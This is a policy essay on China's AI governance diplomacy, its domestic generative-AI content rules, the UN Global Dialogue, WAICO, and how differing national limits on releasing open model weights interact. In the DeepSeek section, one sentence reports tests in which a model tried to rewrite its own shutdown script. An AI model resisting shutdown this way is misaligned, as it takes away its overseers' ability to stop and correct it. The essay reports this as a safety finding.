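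Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude from the speeches that the central feature of this language is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". Diplomats repeat terms such as fairness, inclusiveness and people-centred development but barely define them. The vagueness lets China gather support from very different governments while avoiding specific legal standards and outside scrutiny. The two scholars also find that the diplomats pass over surveillance, data governance and enforcement.

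The counts support the claim about development much better than the claim about intention. Counting themes does not measure how vague a passage is, and no count can show that the vagueness was deliberate. The study also has no comparison group. American and European diplomats also talk about "trustworthy" AI without defining it, and a comparison might show that Chinese speeches are vaguer than most or that they are ordinary UN prose. The 2023 Initiative, which falls outside the study period, mentions personal privacy and the illegal collection of data, so China has not been entirely silent on data.

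Still, the interpretation is plausible, and Baldursson describes much the same habit more kindly in a remark about negotiators who accept different readings of a term. The habit is a fault if the parties stop at a vague phrase, because they have then agreed on very little. If they begin with the phrase and later agree on a specific practice, they are doing roughly what Zeng recommends.

### The American objection

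The United States rejected this approach at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before Ma spoke in New York. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He preferred to rely on independent, sovereign nations.

Ma did not mention the United States, but parts of his speech can be read as an answer to it. He said that China supports the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, warned against letting AI become "an instrument of hegemony", and said its governance must not belong exclusively to wealthy nations. China has kept to this position. In September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down. According to Xinhua's *AI development,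 governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo replied that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and repeated China's support for the UN.

Both governments appeal to sovereignty but draw opposite conclusions from it. An American official could argue that a global regulator would slow useful technology and give governments that censor their citizens a say over everyone's AI. China would reply that without a common forum, the countries that own the technology make the rules for the rest. The distribution of computing power supports that worry. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But the same figures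 put China well ahead of almost every country it offers to speak for.

The objection also matters for the choice between Sun's wording and Ma's. Without the United States, which has most of the computing power, the rest of the world could build a broad consensus but not universally accepted rules.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN has set up something much weaker than what Kratsios rejected. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can talk, and a separate scientific panel. The Dialogue lets governments compare their rules but cannot make a country change them. The organisers put the differences between those rules on the agenda. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that one of the Dialogue's four themes includes "interoperability between governance approaches".

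The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States took part, but only at the working level. Tanner and colleagues report that its speaker, Katie Strickland, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

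The meeting produced no treaty or common standard. Its main result was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh the risks and build real capacity, and that lasting gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Few governments would dispute either. Participants also worried that regions are governing AI in increasingly different ways, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

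During preparations for the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development therefore matches what governments in general say they want, which helps explain its appeal better than any shared philosophy of harmony does. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

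### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

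WAICO's principles include respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations", according to BRICS Africa Channel. In its account, the ministry does not explain what WAICO will do when members' rules conflict. RCC lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that systems are interoperable and supporting open source. The first two are in tension, because regulators use "harmonising" to mean making standards alike, which is closer to *tong* than to *he*, while interoperability lets standards stay different. An organisation can do both, for example with identical plugs and different safety laws, but WAICO's members will have to decide which rules should be the same.

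Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which unnamed participants doubted that WAICO matters much. They saw few high-level signatories, no Western countries and few African ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They were wrong about Africa if they meant the membership, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders and twelve Asian ones. Their complaint about commitments is fairer, since China has so far promised mainly help. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

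South Africa, represented by its science minister, Blade Nzimande, was among the signatories. Signing shows that a government wants to be a member, but not whether it shares China's view of sovereignty or simply wants the training and technology. Kazakhstan evidently saw no need to choose between Chinese and American ideas of how to govern AI. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, and in July its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

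## Two tests: China's own AI rules and dangers that cross borders

China asks other countries to respect difference, so a fair test is how much difference it allows at home. Its rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, are part of the evidence.

### What the rules require of content

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government departments issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Universities and companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

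Article 4 requires services and their users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. The list includes democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony (和谐). The article also bans content that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. Other bans protect the political order, including those on inciting people to overturn the socialist system and on "harming the nation's image". The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

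A provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Users may report services for violations, but the Measures give them no way to challenge the rules.

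The final wording is looser than the April 2023 draft's. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* required AI-generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values". Read literally, this would have applied even to content unrelated to politics, such as a recipe.

Later rules added duties without removing the values clause. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Two months later, a national standard took effect and turned the values clause into tests companies can run. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of violating core socialist values. Companies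 are to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of all 31 risks.

A model that refuses every awkward question fails. Companies also compile one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse, and they draw their tests from both. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A Chinese chatbot is therefore supposed to discuss the political system, provided that its answers don't harm the national image. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters meant it to support the registration of public services, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zeng's Institute of Automation helped to draft it, although Zeng is not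 among the named main drafters.

By September 2026, a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. According to Xinhua, the campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Most governments would share those aims, though a censor can also call a true report false. The total doesn't show how much of the removed material was political.

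### Where variety is allowed and where it stops

Much else in Chinese AI varies widely. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) starts from the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state helps plan the electricity, data centres, chips and education that AI needs, and companies compete on that foundation. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and investment. Yu calls this "managed pluralism".

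The state also influences how the companies compete. Yu reports that purchasing rules, tax breaks and informal guidance push state-linked data centres from Nvidia's chips towards Chinese ones. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* gives a milder account of the government as an investor, regulator and customer acting in "non-coercive ways". Both accounts can be true, since a customer as large as the Chinese state can influence a company without giving it orders.

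The Interim Measures limit variety in political content offered to the public. Doubao and Qwen, chatbots from the rival companies ByteDance and Alibaba, can differ in price, personality and coding skill, but neither may produce text urging people to overthrow the socialist system. Local officials can choose how to enforce such bans. Those in Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves and published explanations of AI's risks.

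Foreigners can do more with Chinese AI than the Chinese public can. Several Chinese companies release their models with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, use and change them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the weights of Chinese models contain some "political discipline". A developer in Brazil can try to train it out, but a developer in Chengdu who did the same could not lawfully offer the public a service that produced banned content. This fits China's diplomacy, which leaves each government to regulate content in its own country.

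### Does the principle shield conformity at home?

Critics of China's approach see its appeal to differences between countries as cover for conformity within them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes information control as a "core design requirement" of China's domestic AI governance. In ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), Tom Abram of France's Foundation for Strategic Research says that China regulates AI primarily to keep society stable and preserve the party's control over information, and that abroad it wants to avoid restrictions based on human rights.

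Chinese users have the most reason to object to China's content rules, but a principle about relations between states gives them no standing to do so. Their government can present its restrictions as part of Chinese civilisation and ask foreigners to respect them. Yan Ying wanted ministers to tell the duke where he was wrong, and by that standard this use of the principle protects sameness within China.

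The Carnegie Endowment goes further, arguing that China wants AI values and standards worldwide to mirror the Chinese Communist Party's domestic norms. Pursuing that goal would violate the principle rather than just use it as an excuse. The Endowment cites China's infrastructure exports and its companies' growing share of foreign markets, but low prices could also explain those sales.

China's defenders can reply that every state limits content. Germany, for example, makes Holocaust denial a crime. They can add that non-interference concerns who may change a country's rules, not whether those rules are good. Similarly, a person may think the neighbours are too strict with their children and still have no right to change the children's bedtime.

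Judging a rule is different from enforcing it, and this distinction protects Zeng's argument, which requires only that countries cooperate despite their disagreements. The comparison with Germany is weaker, because a German can campaign to repeal the law on Holocaust denial, whereas a ban on harming the nation's image can cover criticism of the ban itself. Foreigners can also criticise a rule without violating non-interference, which forbids coercion. If Chinese officials say the principle applies only between states, they cannot also cite it as evidence that their government values differences among its own people.

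Abram is a critic who accepts the case for cooperation. He thinks the EU mainly wants to protect individuals from intrusion, while China wants to empower the state to protect the social and political order. He still recommends that they work together on AI, and suggests that Europe could learn from China's rules on deepfakes and labelling. For example, both could require the same label on a fake video, the EU to protect the viewer and China to prevent unrest.

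### Ten countries and one open model

Non-interference is easiest to defend when a country's rules affect only that country. Releasing an AI model's weights openly affects other countries too.

Ten countries use the same test to score, from 0 to 100, how much an AI model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Each country lets its developers release a model's weights if the model scores no higher than the national limit. The limits are 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 35, 40, 40, 45 and 80.

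A developer in the tenth country releases a model that scores 70. The other nine would have forbidden it, but people in all of them can now download it. Banning downloads would help only a little, since an attacker in one country can strike a hospital in another. The limit that matters everywhere is the highest one:

effective limit = max(20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 35, 40, 40, 45, 80) = 80

The effective limit for all ten countries is the laxest country's limit, 80, not the average, 38. If the strictest country lowers its limit from 20 to 10, the effective limit is still 80. If the laxest country lowers its limit from 80 to 50, the effective limit falls to 50. If it lowers its limit to 30 instead, the country at 45 becomes the laxest, and the effective limit is 45.

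This assumes that someone in the tenth country can build a model that scores above 45. If nobody can, the country's lax limit does no harm for now, so an agreement needs to include the countries with capable developers first. Countries can limit the damage after a release by repairing vulnerable software, but nobody can recall the weights, so a stricter limit adopted later applies only to new models. Different limits are safer for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it.

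Now suppose the same ten countries have different rules on local-language content. One requires AI tutors in its schools to teach in the national language and use the official spelling, while another leaves this to teachers. Neither choice affects pupils elsewhere, so the countries need not agree. The first country's rule may still harm people at home, such as children who speak a minority language.

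### A company's answer to the same problem

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, published a policy on releasing open weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest available open model and with the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

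A model weaker than the strongest open one in a given area is rated L1 and can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the strongest open one is rated L2 and needs an analysis of its most serious risks and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee. A model that matches the leading closed ones is rated L3, and the company will release its weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin.

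Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because downloaded copies don't include them. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

The comparison with existing open models makes sense for one company, since a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. But it lets a developer that releases a stronger open model raise the threshold for everyone else. On the invented scale, if the strongest open model scores 50, a DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once a rival releases an open model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model is only L1.

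The policy is also voluntary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from the company's teams, with outside experts joining when necessary, and doubts whether such promises will hold when safety conflicts with profit. Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights but has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The government's content rules add little protection, since they apply to services for the mainland public and the national standard's 31 risks do not mention help with biological weapons or loss of control.

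### How much must be common?

The ten countries need a common minimum set of rules for their remaining differences to be safe. Scholars disagree about what form these rules should take and how much they should cover.

Rostam Neuwirth, a law professor at the University of Macau, argues for binding global regulation. Meng (2024), in *Navigating Latest Trends in AI Ethics*, reports that Neuwirth cited the political theorist David Held's paradox that shared problems are increasingly global while the means of dealing with them remain national, local and weak. Neuwirth also noted the objection that "soft law" is a contradiction in terms. The ten-country example supports him, because nine careful countries cannot protect themselves if the tenth may ignore them. But a treaty binds only the countries that join. If it also requires unanimity, the tenth country can refuse any limit below 80, and its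 lax rule will become law for everyone. The others would have to offer it something in return or pressure it.

Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, doubts that the world can agree on a single ethical framework. According to UNU's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), he thinks imposing one would be intellectually fragile and politically divisive. He would rather make AI systems predictable, auditable and controllable in every country. Inspectors who disagree about what freedom means can still check whether a company kept its test records, which gives this approach an advantage over a treaty about values. Still, all ten countries could use identical tests and records while keeping their different limits, so shared procedures would not remove the danger. Ji and Neuwirth disagree less than they seem to, because a binding treaty could consist entirely of technical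 rules.

Ngo Di Lan, of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, wants countries to cooperate on selected risks and accept that their other rules will differ. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with NgoDi Lan* (2025), the researcher names misuse of models, safety failures and systemic bias, and recommends that small groups of countries act without waiting for universal consensus. This is probably the fastest way to begin, and it would work for open weights if the group included every country able to build a dangerous model. However, the list mixes problems that countries have in common with problems that spread between them. A biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants where employers use it, whereas a model that helps attackers can harm people anywhere.

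Zeng has said little about where shared limits should lie. At a seminar in Beijing in September 2024, he said that safety governance responds to risks that "each country faces and cannot fully anticipate", according to China Daily, and is not a competition for international influence. That is a good reason to share warnings and test results, but he named no limit that all countries should adopt. His 2021 argument leaves room for one, because he thinks countries can agree on specific issues for different reasons, and a ceiling on releasing weights is such an issue. They would all have to accept the same ceiling, though, because their safety depends on uniformity on that point.

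The table applies this reasoning to five issues.

| Issue | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights of models that could help cause mass harm | One rule, which countries may tighten | Anyone can download the weights, and nobody can recall them |
| AI in the control of nuclear weapons | One rule | One state's error could kill people in many others |
| Labels on AI-generated images and video | Compatible rules | Files cross borders, so software must be able to read foreign labels, but penalties can differ |
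| Patient privacy in an AI system that two countries share | Compatible rules | Hospitals need common technical safeguards, though the countries may still disagree about access by the state |
| Local-language content in schools | No coordination | One country's choice does not affect pupils elsewhere |
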